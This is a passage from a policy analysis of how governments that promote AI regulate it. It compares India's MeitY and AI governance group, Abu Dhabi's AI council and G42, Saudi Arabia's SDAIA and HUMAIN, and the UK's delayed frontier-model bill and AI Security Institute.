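| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of Electronics and IT |
| Others from MeitY | Representation for the ministry | Junior minister (vice-chair) and secretary |
| Other ministries and departments | Home affairs, external affairs, science, telecoms | Economic affairs, science, telecoms, National Security Council Secretariat |
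| Advisers | NITI Aayog (a government think tank) and the scientific adviser's office | NITI Aayog's chief executive, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition and data protection regulators, and sector bodies such as the Reserve Bank | None |

The chair passed from a scientific adviser to the minister in charge of the Mission, who also approved the memorandum. MeitY holds three of the ten seats. Two others went to economic officials whom the committee hadn't suggested, and no regulators remain.

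The group's tasks changed less. Six of the nine closely follow the committee's wording, including one to promote "beneficial deployment" of AI and another to study risks and gaps in the law. The three new ones concern the economy. The group must write a ten-year roadmap for using AI, assess effects on jobs in advance, and sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". This sorting could delay some uses. But its criteria are data, skills, legal frameworks and the capacity of workers to adjust, so safety would count only if the legal frameworks covered it.

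MeitY also set up an expert committee, chaired by Krishnan, to advise the group. Its members include academics and three industry bodies, including the software companies' association, according to Nadkarni's April column. Regulators, however, have no seats on the group itself, and Nadkarni reports that their absence raised questions in India about how complete the new structure was.

The government removed several bodies that, in the terms of Tirole's argument for advocates, had a reason to look for evidence of harm. It may have had other motives, since a group that deals with jobs and growth needs economists, and an independent regulator might not want to sit under a minister. The committee had called its list of members illustrative, and the memorandum gives no reasons for the changes. Regulators kept all their powers, but the group can settle a position without consulting the Reserve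 Bank or the competition commission, which it would have to do if they were members.

The group's early plans combined both jobs. Officials told Aryan in April that it would steer most funding to a few uses in health care, farming and education, with measurable results expected in 12 to 18 months. They also expected the group to push for a legal framework covering foreign as well as Indian companies, though the law had no deadline. Still, a body with this membership was now asking for binding duties on developers, which the guidelines had avoided five months earlier.

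### Strict duties for content, none for models

MeitY had already shown that it could impose strict rules. In February 2026 it amended India's IT rules to cover AI-generated images, sound and video that appear real. Platforms such as X and Instagram must remove such content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it, as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported. The rules also require platforms to detect and label synthetic content, with exceptions for routine editing and good-faith educational work. MeitY soon proposed requiring labels to stay on screen for the whole length of a video.

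MeitY had no comparable rule requiring developers to test new models for dangerous abilities or tell the government about them before release. At India's AI summit in February, the government presented a set of "New Delhi Frontier Commitments", according to MLex's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier Commitments at AI summit* (2026), but these are not legally binding.

The multitask model predicts this pattern for a ministry with a promotion mission. Deepfakes are easy to see, and taking one down places no burden on Indian model developers. A testing duty would have benefits that are hard to count, and it would burden companies that the Mission funds.

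The same pattern could have other causes, though. MeitY could tighten content duties by amending rules under an existing law, while model duties might need a new one. The content rules also give the state more control over what people publish, which a government may want for reasons that have little to do with safety. The Gemini episode in 2024 makes that explanation hard to dismiss. Press bodies demanded the withdrawal of the proposed amendments, and the Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship".

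MeitY's treatment of WhatsApp in July 2026 suggests that its caution about regulation depends on what it is regulating. WhatsApp wanted to offer optional usernames, and MeitY feared that criminals would exploit them. The ministry gave the company three days to explain why the feature shouldn't face regulatory action and asked it to hold the Indian launch, according to Nadkarni's column that month. The feature had nothing to do with AI models, but MeitY was asking a foreign company, under existing law, to wait for its approval before releasing a product, two years after dropping the same idea for AI.

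### The turn towards a law

As late as December 2025, MeitY did not want a separate AI law. Krishnan said one was unlikely at that stage (Singh 2025, *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*). EconoTimes reported that on 19 December the government told the upper house of Parliament that existing laws and sector regulators were sufficient.

Six months later the ministry had changed its position. On 11 June 2026 Vaishnaw said that India needed a new law because AI had made the world very different from 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act. On 3 July Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". On 9 July he announced that the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

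Krishnan attributed the change partly to the United States, which he said had been the most vocal opponent of regulating AI but was now regulating access to some frontier models. According to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he also said that India had exchanged views with the EU and with members of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative. Officials wanted a framework that dealt with frontier risks but left start-ups enough flexibility.

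The Reserve Bank, a separate regulator, required risk assessments while MeitY was still discussing whether India needed a law. In early June it gave banks and other firms it supervises until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks that frontier AI posed to them. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI models that banks buy from outside suppliers. Risk assessment is one step higher on the obligation scale than the labels that MeitY's revised 2024 advisory asked for on unreliable models.

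This comparison has limits. The Reserve Bank already had powers over banks and regular contact with them, and it placed the duties on firms that use AI, whereas MeitY would have to write rules for developers, some of them abroad. The Reserve Bank had also commissioned the report from which MeitY's committee took "Innovation over Restraint", so being separate from the Mission hadn't always made it stricter in principle. Still, the comparison suggests that officials in Delhi and Mumbai could see a case for frontier duties by June 2026.

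On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised to publish the consultation paper within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety but said that industry must take "the primary responsibility" for risks such as cyberattacks and deepfakes. He announced the tender for more GPUs in the same speech, and Aryan reported that the government would guarantee suppliers that the chips would be used for up to five years. Suppliers would have that guarantee, but the planned law did not yet have a public draft.

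On 23 October, Vaishnaw still said only that the paper would come within weeks, and by 6 December it was a month late. MeitY explained that advanced AI models had developed further. According to Hindustan Times, this explanation came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption.

### How much the Mission explains

MeitY rejected an AI law in December 2025 and began work on one in July 2026. Its dual role in promoting AI and setting AI policy can't by itself explain the change, because the ministry has run the Mission since 2024. It was also still promoting AI when it changed course, funding more models and planning to buy more chips. A simple version of the thesis, in which a ministry with a promotion mission keeps safety duties light, doesn't predict this change.

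Sincere judgement explains officials' earlier caution about legislating quite well. In 2024 Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that India didn't need a comprehensive AI law yet. Most civil society representatives agreed, although some activists distrusted the industry's lobbying for self-regulation. People with no stake in the Mission therefore held much the same view as MeitY. Officials changed their position as frontier models became more capable, as one would expect if they had meant what they said about risk.

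Foreign influence probably affected the timing. Krishnan cited the American change of course, and India was in talks with a US-led group about access to computing power. But he presented the American change as a sign of how thinking had evolved, and there is no public record of American officials asking India to keep its rules light or to tighten them.

India's lack of leading frontier developers explains less, because the 2024 advisory and the planned framework both reached foreign companies that offer AI in India. The lack might make duties on domestic models seem unnecessary, but it could also let the government impose model duties that fall mainly on foreign companies.

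Weak administration is a more plausible explanation for the delay in imposing duties on AI models. Parliament passed India's data protection law in August 2023, but it takes full effect only in May 2027. MeitY's 2023 blueprint for a broader Digital India Act mentioned regulating high-risk AI systems, but the act had stalled by the end of 2025. The ministry is also far from its GPU target, so delays have affected AI promotion as well as safety. But weak capacity doesn't explain why MeitYaccomplished a three-hour takedown rule and a three-day ultimatum to WhatsApp while leaving model duties for later.

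Promotion could still have made MeitY slower to act. A ministry that wants to protect a young industry may demand more evidence of danger before it imposes a duty, then act once it has that evidence. This would fit both the committee's argument about a "nascent" industry and the later turn. It is hard to confirm, because nobody knows when a ministry without the Mission would have acted. The Reserve Bank is the closest comparison, and it acted only about a month before MeitY's first drafting work.

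The planned law may offer better evidence of the Mission's influence on safety obligations. Ministers excused start-ups from the 2024 advisory, and officials now want flexibility for them again. An exemption for all small firms could simply reflect the cost of compliance. An exemption for models the Mission had funded would be stronger evidence, as would a rule letting the Mission's Safety Institute approve those models while foreign developers had to satisfy a different body.

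## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: the state as owner, promoter and rule-maker

In Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the man who chairs the council in charge of AI policy also chairs the emirate's main AI company. Saudi Arabia separates these roles a little more, with one state authority promoting and regulating AI and the state's investment fund owning the leading AI company. In India, by contrast, the ministry takes shares in some of the start-ups it supports, but its officials don't run them.

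### Abu Dhabi's council and its companies

Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, the UAE's president and Abu Dhabi's ruler, set up the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council on 22 January 2024. Seven weeks later the council announced the creation of MGX, a technology investment company. Its founding partners were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the AI company G42, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

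The council also makes policy. The Abu Dhabi Media Office says it drives AI regulation in the emirate and leads funding, investment and research programmes. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, told one meeting that the council's core objective was to develop and carry out policies on AI investments, research and applications. The office's press release about that meeting covers projects, investment opportunities and ways to attract leading AI companies, but not safety. Members may have discussed safety without the release mentioning it.

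At least seven of the eleven members on the official list also run, chair or help direct a company or investment fund. The table lists their other posts, drawn mostly from Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council*.

| Council member | Other posts |
|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed (chair) | Chairman of G42 and of MGX; UAE national security adviser |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala; vice-chair of MGX |
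| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chair of Abu Dhabi's finance department and of the telecoms group e&; MGX board member |
| Mohamed Al Suwaidi | UAE investment minister; chief executive of the holding company ADQ |
| Sultan Al Jaber | UAE industry minister; chief executive of the oil company ADNOC |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Head of Abu Dhabi's technology research council; chair of the defence group EDGE |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42; MGX board member |

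Four of these people help direct MGX, and two of them also lead G42. If the council considered a rule requiring G42 to test its models before release, G42's chairman would preside over the discussion and its chief executive could vote on it.

This makes it hard to tell regulatory capture from internal capture. Peng Xiao can argue against a safety duty as a council member without anyone lobbying the government. Tirole's point about withheld information applies more strongly here, because a failed safety test at G42 would be bad news about Sheikh Tahnoon's own company.

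The overlap extends beyond the council. In 2024 the Journal of Petroleum Technology reported that the chairman of Abu Dhabi's health department also chaired Presight, an AI and data company. It also reported that a deal had made Al Jaber chairman of AIQ, which develops AI for the energy industry.

G42 has both state and private investors, including Mubadala, Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. These investors might want safeguards that the council doesn't require. Sheikh Tahnoon may too, since a serious accident would hurt his company as well as the emirate's reputation. It isn't possible to tell from an organisation chart which of these interests will prevail.

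### Binding rules in a free zone

The council seems to have published no rule requiring developers to test their models. The UAE's central bank (CBUAE) issued guidance on AI in February 2026 for the financial firms it licenses. The bank said it wanted to balance new technology with consumer protection and financial stability. The guidance is not legally binding, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI in banking finance in the UAE 2026 legal regulatory considerations* (2026), so it counts as voluntary on the obligation scale.

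The UAE's two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), have much of their own law and can be compared with the rest of the country. ACA Group explains that financial firms in the zones answer to the zones' own regulators instead of the central bank.

DIFC has had binding rules for AI since 1 September 2023, when its Regulation 10 took effect. Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) describes it as among the first UAE legislation to mention AI. The regulation covers systems that process personal data with some autonomy. Firms must tell users what the system does with their data and what limits apply to it. They must also keep a register of how they use such systems and be able to produce risk assessments. High-risk processing is subject to extra conditions on certification,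 human-approved purposes and the appointment of an "autonomous systems officer". Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) details these duties.

On paper, these duties reach the fourth step of the scale, risk assessment and testing, but they concern personal data. A bank in the zone would have to explain a chatbot that reads customers' records, but a developer would not have to test whether its model could help someone write malware.

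Enforcement is harder to establish. Noqta's *DIFC Regulation 10 AI compliance Dubai 2026* (2026) reports that the compliance deadline was 1 January 2026 and that enforcement has begun, but Mayer Brown wrote later that month that the certification requirements were still to come. DIFC's commissioner of data protection usually issues a decision after investigating a complaint, according to DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement*. A fault that users can't see may therefore never reach the commissioner. There seems to be no published penalty under Regulation 10.

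In June 2026 DIFC proposed adding "safety", including safeguards against physical harm, to the principles that systems must follow. It also proposed letting the commissioner recognise certificates from other schemes, which would spare firms a second round of checks. Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy proposed changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026) directs comments to Jacques Visser, the chief legal officer of the DIFC Authority, whom Gulf News' *Dubai's DIFC tightens data protection for AI networks* (2023) quoted as the commissioner of data protection. The commissioner's office is therefore fairly close to the body that runs the zone. DIFC also wants to attract AI business, and Gulf News' *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* (2026) reported that it calls itself an "AI-native jurisdiction".

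DIFC also promotes AI, but it has imposed binding duties. One plausible reason is that a financial centre competes for foreign banks, which want predictable rules and customers who trust them. If so, promotion has strengthened safety duties here, at least where users can see the result.

ADGM has published penalties that name the company, so outsiders can see whom its commissioner has punished. The known cases involve small penalties and ordinary data protection. ADGM's *Penalty Notice Issued Under Section 55(1)* (2024) is addressed to Okadoc Technologies, which had mishandled a person's request for their own data. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, report that the fine was $20,000 and describe a 2023 case about poor data security at another firm.

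### Saudi Arabia's promoter and data regulator

The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) combines more of these jobs in one organisation. The kingdom created it by royal order in 2019 to lead the national data and AI strategy. One of its three agencies writes data policy, another runs national data infrastructure, and the third promotes AI research and use. The strategy's targets for 2030 include about $20 billion in investment, 300 start-ups and a place among the world's top 15 AI nations, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026). SDAIA also enforces the Personal Data Protection Law, so it regulates the use of data while running some of the systems that hold it.

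The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN, the country's leading AI company, in May 2025 to operate and invest in every part of the AI business, from computing to finished products. SDAIA doesn't own HUMAIN. The law firm HSF Kramer describes SDAIA's mandate as both developing rules for AI and enhancing the AI sector.

This separates the regulator from the owner, but only below the top of government, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is both prime minister and chair of the fund. SDAIA's leaders would have to consider his two roles before ordering HUMAIN to withdraw a product. The state is also a customer, according to DGA Group, which reports that the commerce ministry has adopted HUMAIN's cluster of Nvidia chips.

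### The policies of 2026

Saudi Arabia named 2026 its "Year of Artificial Intelligence" and issued a series of policies that encourage or restrain the use of AI. The table shows their status in summer 2026, and that of the data law.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law | Lawful collection and use of personal data, including in AI systems | Binding |
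| National AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations identify, score, treat and monitor risks | Published, not binding |
| Responsible AI Policy | Risk tiers, registration, testing, labels and audits | Draft, consultation closed |
| AI-First Policy | Government bodies consider AI by default in services and operations | Draft |
| AI Cybersecurity Guidelines, from the National Cybersecurity Authority | Security safeguards through a system's life | Draft, not binding |

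Saudi Arabia had no AI-specific law and had announced no formal process to pass one, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. A draft "AI Hub Law" from 2025 would have let foreign organisations store data in the kingdom under their own countries' laws but, despite its name, wouldn't have regulated AI.

The risk framework is the most detailed of the published documents. An organisation rates how likely a harm is on a four-level scale, from "rare" (less than 1% a year) to "near-certain" (50% or more), and rates its impact from low to catastrophic. It then multiplies the two ratings to get a score from 1 to 16. The law firm Gowling WLG explains the method with SDAIA's example of a government agency that uses a language model to draft reports. In the example, the agency finds eight risks, all medium.

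Multiplying likelihood by severity could make frontier risks look mild. A catastrophe with a 0.9% chance of happening each year scores 1 × 4 = 4, which counts as medium and is the same score as a trivial fault that is almost certain to occur. Only a catastrophe with at least a 50% chance each year gets the top score of 16. The framework covers large general-purpose models, but it sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing them. Organisations also do their own scoring, so HUMAIN would rate its own models.

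The Responsible AI Policy would go further if SDAIA made it binding. It sorts systems into critical, high, limited and low risk, and includes requirements on testing and performance monitoring, according to Access Partnership. It would apply to government bodies, companies, charities and individuals. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation* (2026) reports that organisations would need new consent before training a model on personal data that people had given for another purpose. They would also have to check that their hosting of data and models complied with national data-sovereignty rules. The hosting requirement may protect security, but it could also bring business to domestic data centres such as HUMAIN's.

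There is also a registration duty, which Digital Policy Alert describes as applying to private-sector entities. HUMAIN is owned by the sovereign wealth fund, so whether it has to register could depend on whether such a company counts as a private-sector entity.

In the same year, SDAIA drafted the AI-First Policy, in which it asks for human oversight and data protection as well as faster adoption, so the two policies needn't conflict. But if SDAIA finalised the AI-First Policy quickly and left the testing duties advisory, that would fit the multitask model.

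### Forty-eight decisions without names

SDAIA punishes organisations that break the data law. Its committees issued 48 decisions in 2025, according to *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement* (Alsubaie). The committees can investigate, fine organisations and order them to change their practices. Some cases involved collecting data unlawfully or protecting it badly, and a notable number involved marketing messages sent without consent.

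This is stronger evidence of enforcement than there is for DIFC's Regulation 10, and it suggests that a body with a promotion mission will still enforce some rules. But these are mostly ordinary privacy offences, such as a shop sending unwanted text messages, and punishing them does little to hinder the national AI strategy.

The more useful test would be whether SDAIA has acted against a state-owned company, but Alsubaie does not name the companies involved. Alsubaie describes unwanted marketing as widespread in retail, telecoms and finance, and the state owns large companies in the last two sectors, so some of the 48 could have been state-owned. Without the names, outsiders cannot compare how SDAIA treats state-owned and private companies.

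### Security duties from Washington

The strictest duties on G42 and HUMAIN came from the United States, because both companies need American chips. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not specify these requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to make them public.

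G42 had already made concessions. It removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, and it gave Microsoft the right to audit how it used the technology. For the new chips it built a compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, and had it approved under US guidelines, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 receives US approval for advanced artificial intelligence chip exports*. By February 2026 it had also agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its UAE computing clusters in breach of export rules. TNW reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called this "unprecedented".

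On the obligation scale, these measures reach reporting and inspection, and the United States could also withhold the chips. G42 was evidently able to meet demanding requirements when a supplier insisted on them. But the United States wanted to stop China from obtaining or using the chips, and was not assessing whether G42's models could harm people in Abu Dhabi. A model could pass every check on who had access to it and still give dangerous advice.

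Washington soon relaxed the conditions for G42. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply for approval again unless they have become American companies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) also provides for favourable review of licence applications for MGX. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what it means to become an American company.

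The change removed the duties written specially for G42 but left some general restrictions in place. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments, and that the limits on remote access from China no longer apply because they were part of the licences. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that an exporter still needs a licence if, for example, it knows that a chip will train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence user. G42 also has a reason to keep its monitoring, because the Commerce Department considers a company's compliance record when it decides on approval.

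The Commerce Department, which set the security conditions for the chip sales, has a promotion mission of its own. In November it justified the sales as a way to promote "continued American AI dominance". The July rule has other explanations. It cites the UAE's help during the war with Iran, and Just Security suggests that Emirati investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency venture may have contributed. Helberg had rejected a similar suggestion about the earlier chip approvals, and TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

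Saudi Arabia got no equivalent rule in July, so HUMAIN still needed licences. If G42 now lets its monitoring lapse while HUMAIN keeps its safeguards, the American conditions were probably the main reason the companies had these measures.

### What an owner can do without a rule

In India, anyone can compare the two versions of the ministry's 2024 advisory, or the proposed and actual members of its AI governance group. Abu Dhabi's council has left no comparable public record of drafts. Saudi Arabia does consult on its policies, but the drafts don't show what officials removed before publishing them. HSF Kramer found no published Saudi case law on AI, so it is unclear how a court would treat a dispute with a state-backed developer. Officials and companies in both countries rarely criticise government policy in public.

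Some rival explanations for the light duties look weaker here than in India. SDAIA issued several long policies within months, so it doesn't seem to lack the capacity to write rules. American pressure also seems a weaker explanation, because it tightened the firms' security duties before easing them. A more serious possibility is that there are few models for model duties to cover yet, since Just Security reports that most new Gulf deals apply existing AI instead of trying to build frontier models.

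Ownership also lets these governments act without issuing rules. Sheikh Tahnoon could tell G42 to test a model or delay its release without a law or published order. The obligation scale would not capture these instructions, or an instruction to skip a test.

That private control may not last. In September 2026 TNW reported, citing Bloomberg, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies so that G42 could keep buying chips after April 2027. If they sell, Abu Dhabi may need a written rule to demand what its council's chairman can now ask for as head of G42.

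## The United Kingdom: growth duties, a delayed bill and a testing institute without powers

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised to legislate on the most powerful AI models. Its central plan was to require developers to hand these models to the state's testing institute. By December 2026 the government had not imposed this duty, and the business secretary was arguing against it.

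British ministers have built much of their growth policy around AI, although the British state, unlike Abu Dhabi's, doesn't own a leading AI developer that they might want to protect. Their reason for not passing the AI bill has changed several times.

### A duty promised and postponed

Ministers made the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for a session of Parliament, but didn't list a bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would work to make leading developers' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, according to a briefing by ControlAI, a campaign group. In November 2024 he expected a law within the next year.

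The table shows what happened to the testing duty after that. The last column gives a judgement on whether each reason came from the government's wish to promote AI.

| Date | What happened | Reason given or reported | Promotional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ministers hold back the bill | Staying in step with Washington, and fear of putting off AI companies | The second reason is; the first may be |
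| June 2025 | Kyle plans a wider bill for the next session | Copyright needs settling too | Indirectly |
| October 2026 | The AI minister sees no need for a bill | Nobody can lawfully or practically build a frontier model in Britain | No |
| December 2026 | The business secretary rejects a testing duty | A national law could cost Britain access to new models | Partly |

The first two reasons come from reports in The Guardian, which said that a short bill would have required companies to submit their models for testing, and that ministers worried regulation would make Britain less attractive to those companies. That worry is clearly a fear of losing investment. Aligning with the new Trump administration is harder to classify, because a government might want that for trade or defence as well as data centres.

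A dispute over copyright also delayed the testing duty, though less directly. Ministers had proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out, and musicians, writers and many members of the House of Lords fought the idea. Because Kyle planned to deal with safety and copyright in one bill, the testing duty had to wait for a settlement about who pays for training data. The dispute had nothing to do with whether models could help people cause harm, but it grew out of a measure meant to attract AI developers.

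By October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan was citing copyright as a reason to have no bill at all. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made developing a frontier language model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". It also quoted John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban.

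Narayan also misses the purpose of the duty. Developers can train a model abroad and sell it in Britain, and most do. In the closest British court case on AI training, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about how Stability AI had trained an image model because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. Copyright law may keep training out of the country, but it does not ensure that models sold there are tested.

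### What moved faster

The government expanded its promotion of AI while the testing duty was delayed. In January 2025 it took up the AI Opportunities Action Plan, fifty recommendations by the investor Matt Clifford. The plan called for a twentyfold increase in public computing power by 2030 and for AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get planning permission and electricity more quickly. Ministers chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first zone, and the June 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion for the plan.

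The plan also asked regulators to publish each year how they had enabled growth through AI. It suggested that if they proved too cautious, a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" might license AI pilots that broke existing rules.

In October 2025 ministers proposed something similar, the AI Growth Lab, a regulatory sandbox covering many industries. Officials could switch off or adjust particular rules while a company tried out an AI product. Companies would need a licence, and officials could stop a trial and fine a company that broke the licence terms. The state would therefore have a power at the top of the obligation scale that it lacks over frontier models in general, but only over companies that had asked for relief from other rules.

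Much of this progress is weak evidence that promotion crowded out safety, because ministers can fund computers and pick sites without a new Act but need one to compel a company to hand over a model. The Regulating for Growth Bill is a fairer comparison, since it needs parliamentary time just as a safety bill would. The government has brought that bill forward but has still not published one on frontier models.

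### What a growth duty requires

Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 created Britain's general growth duty. A regulator covered by it must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" when it carries out its functions. In particular, it must consider the importance of acting only when needed and keeping any action proportionate. Ministers decide by order which regulatory functions the duty covers, and in 2024 they extended it to the communications, energy and water regulators.

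"Have regard to" is a fairly weak phrase in English law. For example, a regulator that wants hospitals to retest a diagnostic AI system after every major update must consider the cost to suppliers and whether a lighter rule would do, but it can still require the retests if it decides that patients need them. A court might overturn the decision if the regulator had ignored growth altogether, but would normally let the regulator decide how much weight to give it. Under the government's guidance, the duty also does not automatically override a regulator's other duties.

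A promotion mandate is more demanding than a growth duty. An official who must attract data centres has failed if none arrive, whereas a regulator with a growth duty can comply without producing any growth. The Financial Conduct Authority has an obligation between the two. Since 2023 it has had a secondary objective to advance growth and international competitiveness, as far as it reasonably can without compromising its main objectives.

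Politicians sometimes give growth duties more weight than the law requires. In a Lords debate in June 2026, Lord Harper, a Conservative who served in the previous government, said that regulators should apply AI principles "balanced against their existing duties on growth and innovation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He also opposed creating a single AI regulator.

There seems to be no published case of a British regulator dropping or weakening an AI safety requirement because of the growth duty. Such a case would be hard to identify, since a regulator could also soften a requirement to keep it proportionate. Researchers could test for an effect by comparing decisions by the three regulators added in 2024, before and after the extension, with those of regulators whose duties didn't change. The change of government that July would complicate the results.

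There is better evidence that ministers press regulators in other ways. In January 2025 Jonathan Reynolds, then in an earlier spell as business secretary, replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, which ministers thought was doing too little for growth. He appointed a former head of Amazon's British business as interim chair. The heads of other regulators could infer that they too might be replaced if ministers thought they were doing too little for growth. In the multitask model, this raises the reward for promoting growth much more directly than a duty to "have regard" does.

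None of this explains why Britain has no testing duty, because it has no regulator of frontier models for a growth duty to restrain. The growth duty would matter more if Parliament created such a regulator, because ministers could then decide whether to add it to the list of regulators the duty covers.

### An institute that has to ask

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, a respected body for testing models, in 2023. It was the first of several such institutes around the world, and leading developers have let it test many models before release. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute found two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. The institute can study a model, warn ministers and publish its results, but it has no power to demand a model, require a company to report an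 accident or stop a release.

In February 2025 Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI helping people make chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change.

The new name still marked a narrower remit. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), gives the government's earlier definition of AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. A recruitment system that unfairly rejects applicants could fall under that definition but is hardly a security matter. The institute continued to study the risk of people losing control of AI systems, so its work still covered dangers that the 2024 bill was meant to address.

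The government announced the institute's new name under a headline that presented work on AI security as a way to "unleash growth". Alongside it, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, presenting a developer whose models the institute tests as a partner in growth. Because the institute has no right of access to the models it tests, it has reason to stay on good terms with their developers, though this doesn't show that it went easier on Anthropic.

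The institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was also responsible for the Action Plan. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. A renamed business department took on support for innovative firms, and the culture department brought together powers over online safety.

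This separated the institute from the officials who help start-ups grow, but not from the work of promoting AI. The Cabinet Office now leads the use of AI across the civil service. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government is to drive AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth". Jade Leung is vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to that taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Holding both posts could help her raise safety concerns where ministers set strategy, but it could also make the institute more reluctant to embarrass them.

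In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, the journalist James Ball (2026) contrasts Burnham's priorities, such as the cost of living and social care, with those of the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, who focused on growth and expected AI to provide some of it. If Starmer's growth agenda had been the main obstacle to a testing duty, the duty's chances should have improved in the summer of 2026.

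### Losing access without a law

The voluntary arrangement nearly failed in early September 2026, when Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that some people in Britain feared only Washington would now review frontier models.

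Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), citing Politico, reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that an American official said the aim was to secure US systems first. The official justified controlling access by saying "they're American companies".

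Washington then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Narayan said the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

The institute lost access to a model because a foreign government wanted to see it first, not because of Britain's promotion of AI. It seems to have regained access when that government relented. A British testing duty might not have prevented the loss, because the strongest sanction Britain could use against a foreign developer is to keep its model off the British market, and Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations.

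### Ten gaps and a separate regulator

On 13 October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to four large developers. The institute appeared on the final panel with senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). On 18 November, the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report from its long-term inquiry into AI. The report identifies ten gaps in British policy, which the table matches approximately to the obligation scale. The matching isn't the committee's own.

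| Gap | Nearest step on the obligation scale |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | None, though testing needs one |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Risk assessment and testing |
| No independent check on companies' safety claims | Risk assessment and testing |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Risk assessment and testing |
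| No required evidence of safety before release | Risk assessment and testing |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Incident reporting and inspection |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Incident reporting and inspection |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Power to withhold or withdraw |
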